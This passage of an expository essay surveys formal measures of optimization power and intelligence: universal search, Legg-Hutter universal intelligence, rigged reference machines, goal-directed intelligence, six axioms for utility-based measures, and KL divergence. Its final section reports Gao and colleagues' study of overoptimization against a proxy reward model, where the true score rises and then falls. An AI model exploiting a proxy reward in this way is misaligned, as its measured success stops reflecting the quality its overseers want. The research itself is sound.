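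*T*_U ≤ 2^ℓ(*A*) × *T*_A

This holds for every program that solves the problem, so universal search is slower than the best specialized method by at most a constant factor. The factor depends on the program and not on the size of the problem, but for a 300-bit program it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The base-two logarithm of the bound measures difficulty in bits. It is the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time, minimized over all programs that work. This measure includes the difficulty of finding a clever method. On 20-bit OneMax, hill climbing saves about 13 bits of running time over blind search, if we count only evaluations. If a hill-climbing program is more than 13 bits longer than one that tries every string, universal search finds the answer sooner by trying every string. On 1,000-bit OneMax, hill climbing saves about 986 bits, so it is well worth finding.

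Ray Solomonoff pointed out that experience can reduce the constant. If the solutions to earlier problems shared parts, a searcher can give those parts short names, so new programs that use them are shorter and get more time. Achille and Soatto quantify the benefit. They describe a searcher by the probabilities of its possible paths to a solution and define the *proper time* of a path as its length divided by its probability.

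Dividing the number of steps by the probability of success keeps a searcher from looking fast because of a lucky guess. Suppose the only way to find a 20-bit string is to try candidates one by one. A searcher that guesses the first ten bits and tries every ending needs only 1,024 steps, but its guess is right only once in 1,024 attempts. Its proper time is therefore 1,024 times 1,024, or about a million, the same as for a searcher that tries all the strings.

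Achille and Soatto then prove that the logarithm of the greatest speed-up from past data equals the number of bits that the data and the solution share. This is the number of bits by which having the data shortens the shortest description of the solution. Ten shared bits can make the search about 1,000 times faster. They say the proof is simple algebra once proper time is defined. The same relation held for the lock, where the person who knew that every digit was even had 5 bits of information and needed to try only one combination in 32.

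A second theorem bounds the speed-up by the complexity of the process that generates the problems. If a 20-bit program fully describes that process, past examples can make the search at most about a million times faster, however many there are. Achille and Soatto point out that this goes against the usual view that simple regularities help learning most, since a very simple source leaves little to learn. Large gains from experience require a source with a lot of reusable detail, and they argue that human writing is one, citing evidence that successive stretches of text share more and more information as they get longer. Their predictions for language models depend on that pattern continuing.

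None of these measures can be calculated exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest description in every case. That length also depends on the programming language. For example, hill climbing has a shorter description in a language with a built-in command for it, so it counts as easier to find.

Achille and Soatto also raise the complaint about exhaustive search when they discuss AI progress. If time isn't counted, a system that can check its answers can solve every solvable problem by brute force, without learning anything. They conclude that charts of accuracy against model size can mislead, and that people should measure success per unit of time or computation.

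### Choosing the target, the unit and the reference

Each of these measures gives a definite number only after someone has made further choices.

| Measure | Target | Unit of cost | Reference searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits divided by resources | The same level for every searcher compared | Time, energy, money or earlier optimization | A blind draw from the baseline |
| Expected evaluations | A level that counts as success | One evaluation | None |
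| Black-box complexity | A best outcome for each problem in the class | One evaluation, with computation free | The best searcher for the class |
| Speed-up over blind search | A set of goal states | A cost for each move | A random walk, or draws without repeats |
| Universal search | Whatever the checker accepts | One step of computation | All programs in a chosen language |

The choice of target can change which search method does better. On Trap, the hill climber has a *K* of −1.8 against blind search without repeats if the target is only the best string. If the target also includes the second-best string, blind search needs about 350,000 evaluations and the climber about 59, which gives a *K* of 3.8.

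The unit used to measure a search can also change which searcher ranks as more efficient. Suppose one searcher for a hidden OneMax string makes 10 evaluations but checks a million possible strings against the answers after each, while a hill climber makes 59 evaluations and does almost no other computation. If an evaluation means growing bacteria for a day, the first searcher finishes seven weeks earlier. If an evaluation takes a computer a microsecond, the hill climber finishes long before the first searcher has completed its comparisons.

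## Averaging an optimizer's performance over a class of spaces

The hill climber is far more efficient than blind search on OneMax and far less efficient on Trap, so comparing them on a single problem is weak evidence of which is stronger in general. To fix this, David proposed in the 2008 thread that each optimizer be scored by its average performance over a stated class of spaces, such as all N-by-N topographies. The hill climber and the range climber would then face the same landscapes, and the range climber would score higher because the hill climber gets stuck on a lesser peak whenever it meets a range.

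But someone has to decide how often each kind of landscape appears in the class, and that choice can settle which optimizer wins.

### How the weights pick the winner

Two landscapes on 20-bit strings can stand in for David's. OneMax is a single hill, while the ten-pair landscape is a range of hills where a climber can get stuck with pairs at 00 instead of 11.

A *bit climber* flips each bit once and keeps only the flips that help, which takes 21 evaluations including the random starting string. A *pair climber* tries the three other settings of each of the ten pairs and keeps the best setting for each pair, which takes 31 evaluations.

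Both climbers find the best string on OneMax. The pair climber also finds it on the ten-pair landscape, but the bit climber leaves about half the pairs at 00 and averages 8.0 bits. So if we ignore how much computation each climber uses, the pair climber does better in any class that contains both landscapes, as David expected.

One way to account for the number of evaluations is to subtract its base-two logarithm from the score, since blind search would score roughly that many bits with the same number of evaluations. This takes 4.4 bits off the bit climber's score and 5.0 off the pair climber's.

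| Class | Bit climber | Pair climber | Bit climber, less cost | Pair climber, less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% hills, 1% ranges | 19.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
| Half hills, half ranges | 14.0 | 20.0 | 9.6 | 15.0 |
| 10% hills, 90% ranges | 9.2 | 20.0 | 4.9 | 15.0 |
| Random values | 5.3 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

After the deduction, the bit climber wins if hills make up more than about 95 per cent of the class. If the deduction were a tenth of a bit per evaluation instead, this threshold would fall to about 92 per cent.

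In the last row neither climber has an edge, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. The same is true of "all N-by-N topographies", taken literally and weighted equally. Any advantage David's range climber had there would come only from its extra evaluations. He presumably had in mind landscapes with recognizable hills, but then he needs weights that favour them.

### Every computable environment

A reply in the thread suggested a general way to set the weights: a Solomonoff prior, which favours whatever a short program can produce, with a "simple" reference machine to run the programs. Shane Legg had already published a measure of this kind with Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of an agent π as

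Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| *E* | All environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
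| *V*(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
| *K*(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, on a chosen reference machine |

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. Unlike optimization power, the formula uses the sizes of rewards as well as their order, and it has no baseline distribution over outcomes.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Their example is an IQ question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

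The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which can be very different from its difficulty. An extremely complex environment may still give the full reward no matter what the agent does.

Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure because it only plays chess. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to its score. A simple program that records which actions led to reward after each observation would score higher, since it can exploit regularities in many environments.

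AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run it, but some researchers still use it as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, places "Universal AI" at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence.

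*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt this justification. Shorter programs are better as explanations, but an intelligence test uses programs as questions, and longer ones tend to be harder, so they arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard also recognizes that they can't have it, because with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

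A small change in these weights can reverse the ranking of the two climbers. If the ten-pair landscape takes four bits more to describe than OneMax, OneMax has 94 per cent of their combined weight, and the pair climber ranks higher after costs. If it takes five bits more, OneMax has 97 per cent and the bit climber ranks higher.

### Simple problems that are hard to search

Under a simplicity prior, searchers no longer perform equally on average, but the prior may not help them much. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Tom Everitt, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter give each optimization problem a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. They prove that some searchers then find the best outcome sooner on average than others, if the search space is large enough.

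The no-free-lunch theorems do not apply here because a shuffle can change a problem's weight. A needle in the first position has a short description however large the space is, but at least one of *N* positions needs a description of log₂ *N* − 1 bits or more. Moving the needle to such a position lowers the problem's weight without changing the value distribution.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter then prove that the average number of evaluations still grows in proportion to the size *N* of the space, whatever the searcher does. This is because needle problems have short descriptions, of about log₂ *N* bits plus a fixed number *c*. Each of the *N* needle problems therefore has a weight of about 2⁻ᶜ/*N*, and their combined weight is about 2⁻ᶜ in a space of any size.

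Suppose *c* is 10, so that needle problems have about a thousandth of the total weight. A searcher that solved every other problem instantly would still average at least 512 evaluations on 20-bit strings, and over 500 million on 40-bit strings.

Every computable searcher also has a problem on which it does worst. A program can simulate the searcher on every possible problem and print one where it finds the best outcome last. This program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the searcher's, so the printed problem's weight in the average never becomes negligible as the space grows. But the constants can be tiny. For a searcher with a 100-bit description, the bound is only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space, and Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter call it mainly of theoretical importance.

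These results also depend on averaging the number of evaluations, because one rare failure can take as many evaluations as the space has outcomes. Rare failures matter less when averaging optimization power after a fixed number of evaluations. On 20-bit strings, scoring zero on a thousandth of the weight lowers a searcher's average by at most about 0.02 bits. Average optimization power under a simplicity prior could therefore still distinguish good searchers from poor ones, even though the prior can't make the average search short.

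### Goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, combines an average over environments with the tail fraction of the 2008 measure. Her measure of *goal-directed intelligence* starts with a utility function and a prior over environments. Together they give every policy an expected utility, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. The score then asks how hard it is to do this well by luck:

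*g*(π) = −log₂ P(a randomly programmed policy has at least as much expected utility as π)

Here "randomly programmed" means that coin flips choose the bits of the program, so policies with short programs are more likely.

Kosoy has remarked that Yudkowsky's definition with a universal prior is essentially the version of her measure that ignores limits on computation, once the utility function and the prior are fixed. The correspondence comes from treating policies as the outcomes, ranking them by expected utility, and using a baseline distribution that favours short programs.

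As with Toby's ten million identical bits, this baseline caps the score, so a policy with a 300-bit program can't score more than 300 bits. Legg complained in 2008 that a very simple algorithm could earn a very high score. With Kosoy's measure, hill climbing can't earn one, however large the space is.

The ceiling also applies to exhaustive search, which has a short program too. But if computation is unlimited and only the final result counts, exhaustive search does as well as any method, and every searcher that always finds the best outcome gets the same modest score. The comparison has to limit the computation each program may use to tell them apart.

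Kosoy made her remark while discussing how to compare a method's performance across different goals, where program length causes another problem. Suppose a method takes 300 bits to write down and works equally well for any goal, but the program has to include a description of the goal. The method's ceiling is then 350 bits for a goal that takes 50 bits to describe and 800 bits for one that takes 500, although the method is no better at pursuing the second goal. Kosoy recommends correcting for the length of the goal's description, and subtracting that length brings both ceilings back to 300 bits.

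### Rigging the reference machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. If a translator of *c* bits lets one universal machine run another's programs, the shortest description of any object is at most *c* bits longer on the first machine than on the second. Legg and Hutter conclude that complexity is nearly independent of the machine, since the translator is short for reasonable machines. But the weights are powers of two, so a 100-bit change in length can multiply a weight by 2¹⁰⁰.

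Hibbard shows how far someone can exploit this. He constructs a universal machine that treats programs as follows:

- The one-bit program "1" runs an environment of the designer's choice.
- A program that begins with between one and *n* zeros, followed by a 1, never finishes.
- A program that begins with *n* + 1 zeros runs whatever follows on an ordinary machine.

The chosen environment now has a weight of one half, and all the others together have less than 2⁻ⁿ. If the designer chooses chess and sets *n* to 10, Deep Blue scores almost as high as any agent can. The modified machine is still universal, because it can run every program that the ordinary machine can.

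In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use the same weakness to make AIXI score poorly. They take the first action that a given version of AIXI would choose and construct an environment that gives no reward forever after that action but full reward after any other. On a machine that assigns this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999.

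Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. If this environment has enough weight, following the policy is almost always best. They conclude that the Legg-Hutter score is entirely subjective.

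Prediction doesn't have this problem. A predictor with a universal prior sees what came next whether or not it guessed right, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra errors on a sequence that follows a computable rule. But an agent that never tries an action may never learn what it would have done. If the agent's prior makes it expect disaster from the action, it can keep that belief forever.

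The obvious remedy is to use only natural machines, but nobody has satisfactorily defined "natural". Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another. It failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

Another proposal is to require short translators to and from some standard machine. However, the standard machine must still be chosen, and the requirement may not exclude rigged machines. Leike and Hutter's machine can bring "do nothing" within 0.001 of the top score while needing only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured policy, but "do nothing" can be described very briefly.

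These constructions are deliberately contrived, and they don't show that an ordinary programming language would produce absurd rankings. But the ranking of the two climbers reversed when one description grew by a single bit, so close rankings can depend on the choice of machine even when the machine isn't designed to distort them.

### Restricted classes and practical tests

Hibbard proposes describing environments in an ordinary programming language, with fixed memory and a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum keeps a few very short programs from dominating the score. The maximum makes the class finite, so complex environments can have at least as much weight as simple ones.

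Hibbard also shows that a finite class isn't enough. If environments never return to an earlier state, and all those with the same number of states count equally, every agent gets the same score, because an agent can't use the past to predict the future. He therefore wants actions and observations to be numbers and the programs to use arithmetic, so that similar actions often have similar effects. This biases the class towards environments like the physical world, which he considers necessary for a useful measure.

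A finite class also helps with a second objection, that nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score. The score sums infinitely many terms and, like the difficulty measure from universal search, depends on shortest descriptions, which no program can always find. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition needn't be a practical test. They prefer to define intelligence as an ideal that tests can only approximate, and they compare it with randomness. If passing a fixed list of tests were enough to make a sequence random, someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all.

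Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generate random programs in BF, a language with eight one-character instructions, and add a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol. Each program serves as an environment. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample. The average needs no explicit weights because shorter programs already come up more often.

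Some programs never finish, and no method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, and keep about 90 per cent. They run each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

Legg and Veness expected the choice of language to matter, but not enough to make the test useless. A language designed for handling lists would give more weight to environments with list-like structure, and one designed for logic would favour logical rules. They also considered a very complex reference machine that simulates the real world, which would weight each challenge by about how often it really occurs. They chose a simple machine because a realistic one would be much harder to build.

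*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) goes further and replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks. Each task has a weight, and the agent's performance on the task is a number between 0 and 1. The total is easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, just as David had to choose his class of topographies.

### A profile instead of one number

An average also hides which spaces an optimizer does well on. If one optimizer scores 20 bits on hills and 8 on ranges, and another does the reverse, both average 14 bits on an even mixture. Someone who expects to search only ranges would want the second, but couldn't tell that from the averages.

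Legg and Hutter mention that the psychologist David Wechsler wanted intelligence tests to produce a profile of a person's performance in different areas as well as an overall IQ. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) makes something similar possible for machines by letting the tester choose the class of environments. For example, if the agent's actions affect only its rewards and not what it observes, the test measures prediction but not planning. Other classes could cover mazes or board games.

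Their general test gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. It also adjusts the complexity of the environments to the agent's level, so it doesn't waste time on ones that are far too easy or too hard.

A profile can also show performance at each level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, does this with a test that asks for the next terms of a sequence. One example begins Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, and the rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy." The difficulty of an item in bits is

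min over prompts *p* of [ −log₂ P(*p*, given the terms shown) + log₂ τ(*p*) ]

where a prompt is a text that leads a small language model to produce the correct continuation. P is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt, and τ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes while answering. This resembles the difficulty measure from universal search, with prompts in place of programs and a language model in place of a bare universal machine.

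Hernández-Orallo must also ensure that each item has only one reasonable answer, so no other prompt of nearly the same complexity may fit the terms shown and continue them differently. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail this condition because the next letter could be c, if each letter appears one more time than the one before, or d, if every letter after the first appears twice.

In a trial with twelve language models, the rank correlation between an item's difficulty and how well the models did on it was −0.79. The models' abilities on this scale correlated at 0.76 with their scores on a general index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. The test can also certify items up to about 190 bits of difficulty above the strongest model's ability.

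The reference machine is still a choice, and Hernández-Orallo openly chooses one that ties descriptions to human language and culture. A rule that people can state in a few familiar words counts as simple, even if a bare universal machine would need a very long program for it. The correlations suggest this works well for language models. But the reference machine and all twelve systems tested were language models, so the results don't show whether the same items would be hard for a very different kind of optimizer.

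## Whether scores from different spaces can be compared

Averages and profiles both require every optimizer to take the same test. Deep Blue could play only chess, so no shared test can show whether AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself several board games, is better at Go than Deep Blue was at chess. In *A universal score for optimizers*, the forum user levin (2018) proposed a number meant to give such claims a definite meaning.

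### One score for chess and Go

With the logarithm in base two, the score of an agent that takes the action *â* is

C(*u*, *â*) = −log₂ [(number of actions *a* with *u*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*â*)) / (number of all actions)]

where *u*(*a*) is the utility the agent gets from action *a*. For a game, an action is a complete policy, which names a move for every position, and its utility is the probability of winning against a fixed set of opponents. Apart from counting actions instead of outcomes, this is optimization power with a uniform baseline.

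levin points out that picking at random earns the same score in any setting, under some assumptions, and that the same may be roughly true of picking the best of *k* random actions. This gives the scale a common anchor, since a random player is equally unlikely to earn 20 bits at chess and at Go.

Nobody can measure a strong player's score by sampling random policies, because practically all of them lose. levin suggests sampling mostly good policies and then correcting for the bias, but this requires a better player than the one being tested.

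The rules of the two games also affect the scores. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and makes about 40 moves in a game, while a Go player has about 250 and makes about 75. If only one sequence of moves counted as success, a player who found it would score about 205 bits at chess and about 600 at Go. So Go allows far higher scores than chess, regardless of who is playing.

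The post gives a simpler case of the same problem. An agent picks a number from 1 to 10, and its utility is the number it picks. It picks 8. The game then repeats, and the agent picks 8 every time. Its utility is now the sum of its picks.

| Rounds | Sequences with at least as high a sum | All sequences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 1.7 bits |
| 2 | 15 | 100 | 2.7 bits |
| 3 | 84 | 1,000 | 3.6 bits |
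| 4 | 495 | 10,000 | 4.3 bits |

An agent that picks 8 every round scores about 64 bits after 100 rounds. An agent that plays one round and picks 10, the best possible choice, scores only 3.3 bits, which the first agent exceeds by its third round. levin calls this a paradox and suspects that it comes from the way volumes grow with dimension.

In a comment, Vanessa Kosoy suggested counting programs instead of actions and treating shorter programs as more probable. The program that always picks 9 beats the agent however many rounds there are, and its probability doesn't depend on the number of rounds. If it comes up once in 1,000 random programs, the agent's score can't exceed about 10 bits.

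The scores then depend again on which machine runs the programs. Kosoy says that her measure, goal-directed intelligence, changes by at most a fixed number of bits from one universal machine to another. A change of machine that shifts scores by up to 50 bits therefore could not reverse a 500-bit gap between two agents, but it could reverse a 10-bit gap. Her measure is also very hard to compute. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that her related definition of agency requires maximizing over all utility functions and all universal machines.

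Alex Mennen, another commenter, objected that merging very similar actions into one changes the score. In Go, for example, the empty board has 361 points, but there are only 55 different opening moves if rotations and reflections count as the same move. If the centre point were the only best opening, choosing it would score 8.5 bits among 361 moves and 5.8 among 55. levin agreed with the objection and had no firm solution.

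The same reply concedes that naming a number is easier than playing chess, and that a score which ignores computation can't capture that difference. It suggests that the length of the shortest proof that an action achieves its utility might help, but doesn't develop the idea.

### A ranking that reverses

Raw bits can be a very misleading measure of ability. The hill climber always solves OneMax, a smooth problem, on strings of 100 bits, and takes about 450 evaluations on average. Only one string in 2¹⁰⁰ is a solution, so the climber scores 100 bits.

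The rugged problem is like the ten-pair landscape but has ten groups of three bits, for 30 bits in all. A group adds 2 to the value if it is 111, 1 if it is 000, and nothing otherwise. The hill climber again finds the best string only once in 1,024 runs. A *triple searcher* works like the pair climber but tries all eight settings of each group. It finds the best string every time, after 71 evaluations, and scores 30 bits.

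We can compare the results against an ordinary method by calculating active information, log₂(*q*/*p*), with the hill climber as the shared reference instead of blind search. Here *q* is the searcher's chance of success and *p* is the hill climber's chance on the same problem.

| | Hill climber on the smooth problem | Triple searcher on the rugged problem |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | 100 bits | 30 bits |
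| Searcher's chance of success | 1 | 1 |
| Reference climber's chance | 1 | 1/1,024 |
| Advantage over the reference | 0 bits | 10 bits |

The hill climber is far ahead on raw scores, but the triple searcher is ahead in the comparison with the reference. Both calculations are correct. A random draw would match the climber's result much less often than the triple searcher's, but anyone with a standard hill climber can reproduce the climber's result.

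The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of baseline did. The advantages are again 100 and 30 bits if the reference is a single random draw, but both are zero if it is the triple searcher, because that searcher also solves the smooth problem, in 233 evaluations.

An advantage of zero doesn't prove that a searcher is weak, either. The triple searcher would also have scored zero if we had watched it only on the smooth problem. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made this point with two agents that are identical except for their goals, one easy and the other impossible. A measure could score them equally because they are otherwise the same, or score the first higher because it reaches its goal. The commenter concluded that we should compare only agents with the same utility function. The person who replied agreed that comparing agents with different goals can be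 unfair, and guessed that the agent with the easy goal would score higher.

Running both searchers on both problems is enough to rank them here. The triple searcher always solves both, while the hill climber nearly always fails on one, so the triple searcher ranks higher however the problems are weighted. Such clear cases are rare, and in all others the ranking depends on the weights.

### Whether utilities help

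Mennen's other objection was that the score ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one agent has three actions with utilities 0, 0.9 and 1 and takes the one worth 0.9, while another has actions worth 0, 0.1 and 1 and takes the one worth 0.1. Both score 0.6 bits. Mennen thought the first was clearly the better optimizer. An agent that doesn't know its payoffs exactly could prefer 0.9 to 1 through a small error, but only a large error would make it prefer 0.1 to 1. levin replied that the two are equally good optimizers, even if one gets a better payoff, since only the order of utilities matters when nothing is uncertain.

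When results are uncertain, an ordering of outcomes isn't enough to rank agents. An example from the 2024 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, compares two agents. One reaches the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise. The other reaches the second best 99 per cent of the time and the fourth best otherwise. The first agent is more likely to get the best outcome, but the second is more likely to get at least the second best, so which agent is better depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

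Averaging their bits ranks the two agents, but the ranking depends on the baseline probabilities. With eight equally likely outcomes, the first agent averages 2.2 bits and the second 2.0. If the four best outcomes instead have baseline probabilities of 20, 5, 70 and 5 per cent, the first averages 1.2 bits and the second still averages 2.0. Averaging in effect treats bits as utilities, although nobody chose them to represent what either agent wants.

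A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defended orderings by separating optimization from agency. An agent needs utilities because it chooses between gambles, but gradient descent and natural selection move a state up an ordering without making such choices. This is a reasonable way to use the words, but it doesn't help an observer who has to rank two processes with uncertain results, because the observer must then weigh the gambles.

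*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a measure that includes utilities. It subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every utility, then computes the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With three equally likely outcomes, reaching the best one scores 0.93 bits if the utilities are 0, 0.9 and 1, but 0.14 bits if they are 0, 0.1 and 1. This formula still gives both of Mennen's agents a score of zero, because each reached the second best of three outcomes and the worst contributes nothing to the total.

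The score also depends on outcomes that never happen. Adding one with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises the score from 0.93 bits to 1.58. The post says that such additions can make the score arbitrarily low, but by its own formula they raise it towards the ordinary optimization power.

The post also reviews an idea from John Wentworth, which turns a utility function into a probability distribution so that maximizing expected utility becomes minimizing a description length in bits. The difference in description length between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utilities. Doubling all the utilities doubles this difference, even though the preferences stay the same.

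### Six conditions and what satisfies them

The post's authors, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, then asked what an ideal measure based on utilities should look like. The measure takes a default distribution *p* over outcomes, the distribution *q* that the optimizer brings about, and a utility function *u*. They wanted it to meet six conditions:

1. Small changes in *p*, *q* or *u* cause only small changes in the score.
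2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing.
4. The score is zero if *q* has the same expected utility as *p*.
5. With the same *p* and *u*, a higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. A gamble between two results scores the average of their scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Conditions 2 and 3 are included because utilities have no natural unit or zero point. The authors also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird", but did not define this formally.

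Yudkowsky's measure fails conditions 1, 4 and 5. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives equal chances of the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that every measure that meets all six conditions has the form

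OP(*p*, *q*, *u*) = (expected utility under *q* − expected utility under *p*) / *s*

where *s* is a positive unit that can depend on *p* and *u* but not on *q*. The argument is short. By condition 6, each outcome has a score of its own, and an uncertain result gets the average. By condition 5, these averages rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern implies that two such scales can differ only in their unit and zero point, and condition 4 fixes the zero point.

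They took this as evidence against the project, because such a measure is just expected utility in some unit, though they left open that a clever choice of unit might be interesting. The result is more damaging for comparisons between spaces, which depend entirely on the unit, because the conditions don't say how to choose it. Commenters on the earlier post had suggested using either the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution or the largest possible gain over the default. Both units fit the conditions, except where they would require dividing by zero. The table applies them to two complete successes.

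| Measure | Best string on 100-bit OneMax | Needle among 2²⁰ strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in standard deviations | 10 | 1,024 |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible | 1 | 1 |
| Optimization power | 100 bits | 20 bits |

A random string has 50 ones on average with a standard deviation of 5, so 100 ones is ten standard deviations above the mean. The needle has a value of 1 and the standard deviation in its space is about 0.001, so it is about 1,000 standard deviations above the mean. The three measures therefore lead to three different answers about which success was greater.

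Some arguments don't need a unit of optimization power. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models an agent's optimizing power as a number *k*. At *k* = 0 the default distribution is unchanged. The expected value of the agent's target never falls as *k* rises, and it approaches the best possible value as *k* grows without limit. Because *k*² would satisfy the same conditions, the number can order degrees of optimization within one model, but a *k* of 5 in two different models needn't represent the same amount of optimization.

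One reader objected to the six conditions, asking why robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it should take less optimization power than getting a menial job, just because the job pays more. The reply was that one may want to give credit only for useful optimization. Conditions 4 and 5 therefore make the measure about how much an agent gains, whereas David and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard a result is to reach.

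MacDermott later worked on a different quantity, goal-directedness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows how to measure it relative to a known utility function or a class of candidate functions, so someone still has to supply the candidates.

### Garrabrant's least disturbance

If one condition must be dropped, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel favour dropping the sixth, following a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations. The proposal starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. It then defines the amount of optimization as the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. An agent that causes a large disturbance for a small gain is credited only with the small disturbance that would have been enough.

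To measure disturbance, they use the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D(*p* ‖ *r*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(*p*(*x*) / *r*(*x*))

If the result is at least as good as the default, the score is the smallest D(*p* ‖ *r*) among all distributions *r* whose expected utility is at least what the agent achieved. If the result is worse, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would raise expected utility back to the default.

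This does give Mennen's two agents different scores. If each agent's three outcomes are equally likely by default, the smallest change from that default that gives the first agent an expected utility of 0.9 assigns its outcomes probabilities of 1/15, 1/3 and 3/5, so it scores 0.49 bits. The second agent settled for a utility of 0.1 when a random choice would have averaged 0.37, so it scores −0.51 bits.

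The measure meets the first five conditions, and it needs no unit of utility because it uses utilities only to rank distributions. But it gives an infinite score to any agent that is certain to reach a single best outcome, because *r* must then assign zero probability to outcomes that have nonzero probability under *p*. Swapping the two distributions in the formula avoids this for successes. An agent certain to reach the best of eight equally likely outcomes then scores 3 bits, the same as under the 2008 measure.

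The sixth condition still fails after the swap. For a fair coin where heads is the better outcome, making heads certain scores 1 bit and leaving the coin undisturbed scores 0. An even mixture of the two lands heads three times in four, but it scores 0.19 bits instead of the average, 0.5.

None of this affects the reversal. Least disturbance depends on probabilities and utilities, not on neighbours, so with the swapped formula the hill climber's success still scores 100 bits and the triple searcher's still scores 30.

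### KL divergence in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already tried to use a divergence to compare two ways of optimizing the same system. They studied language models from the GPT-3 series and used another model, the reward model, to score the answers for quality. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

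The amount of optimization was the KL divergence of the new distribution of answers from the original one. For best-of-*n* there is a formula, with natural logarithms:

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For 1,000 answers, the formula gives a divergence of 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. The average optimization power of the best of 1,000 draws without ties is 10.8 bits. For large *n*, both grow by about one bit each time *n* doubles, and neither depends on the question or the reward model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes the formula as an upper bound, so the true divergence can be smaller.

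Gao and colleagues studied how far one can optimize against a reward model before its scores stop reflecting real quality. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimized against an imitation, the gold score rose and then fell. It followed *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* and *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants α and β were fitted to each case.

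Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for both the rise and the fall. Best-of-*n* stays close to the original model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the previous step's model, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A change unrelated to the reward can add divergence without improving the score, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly.

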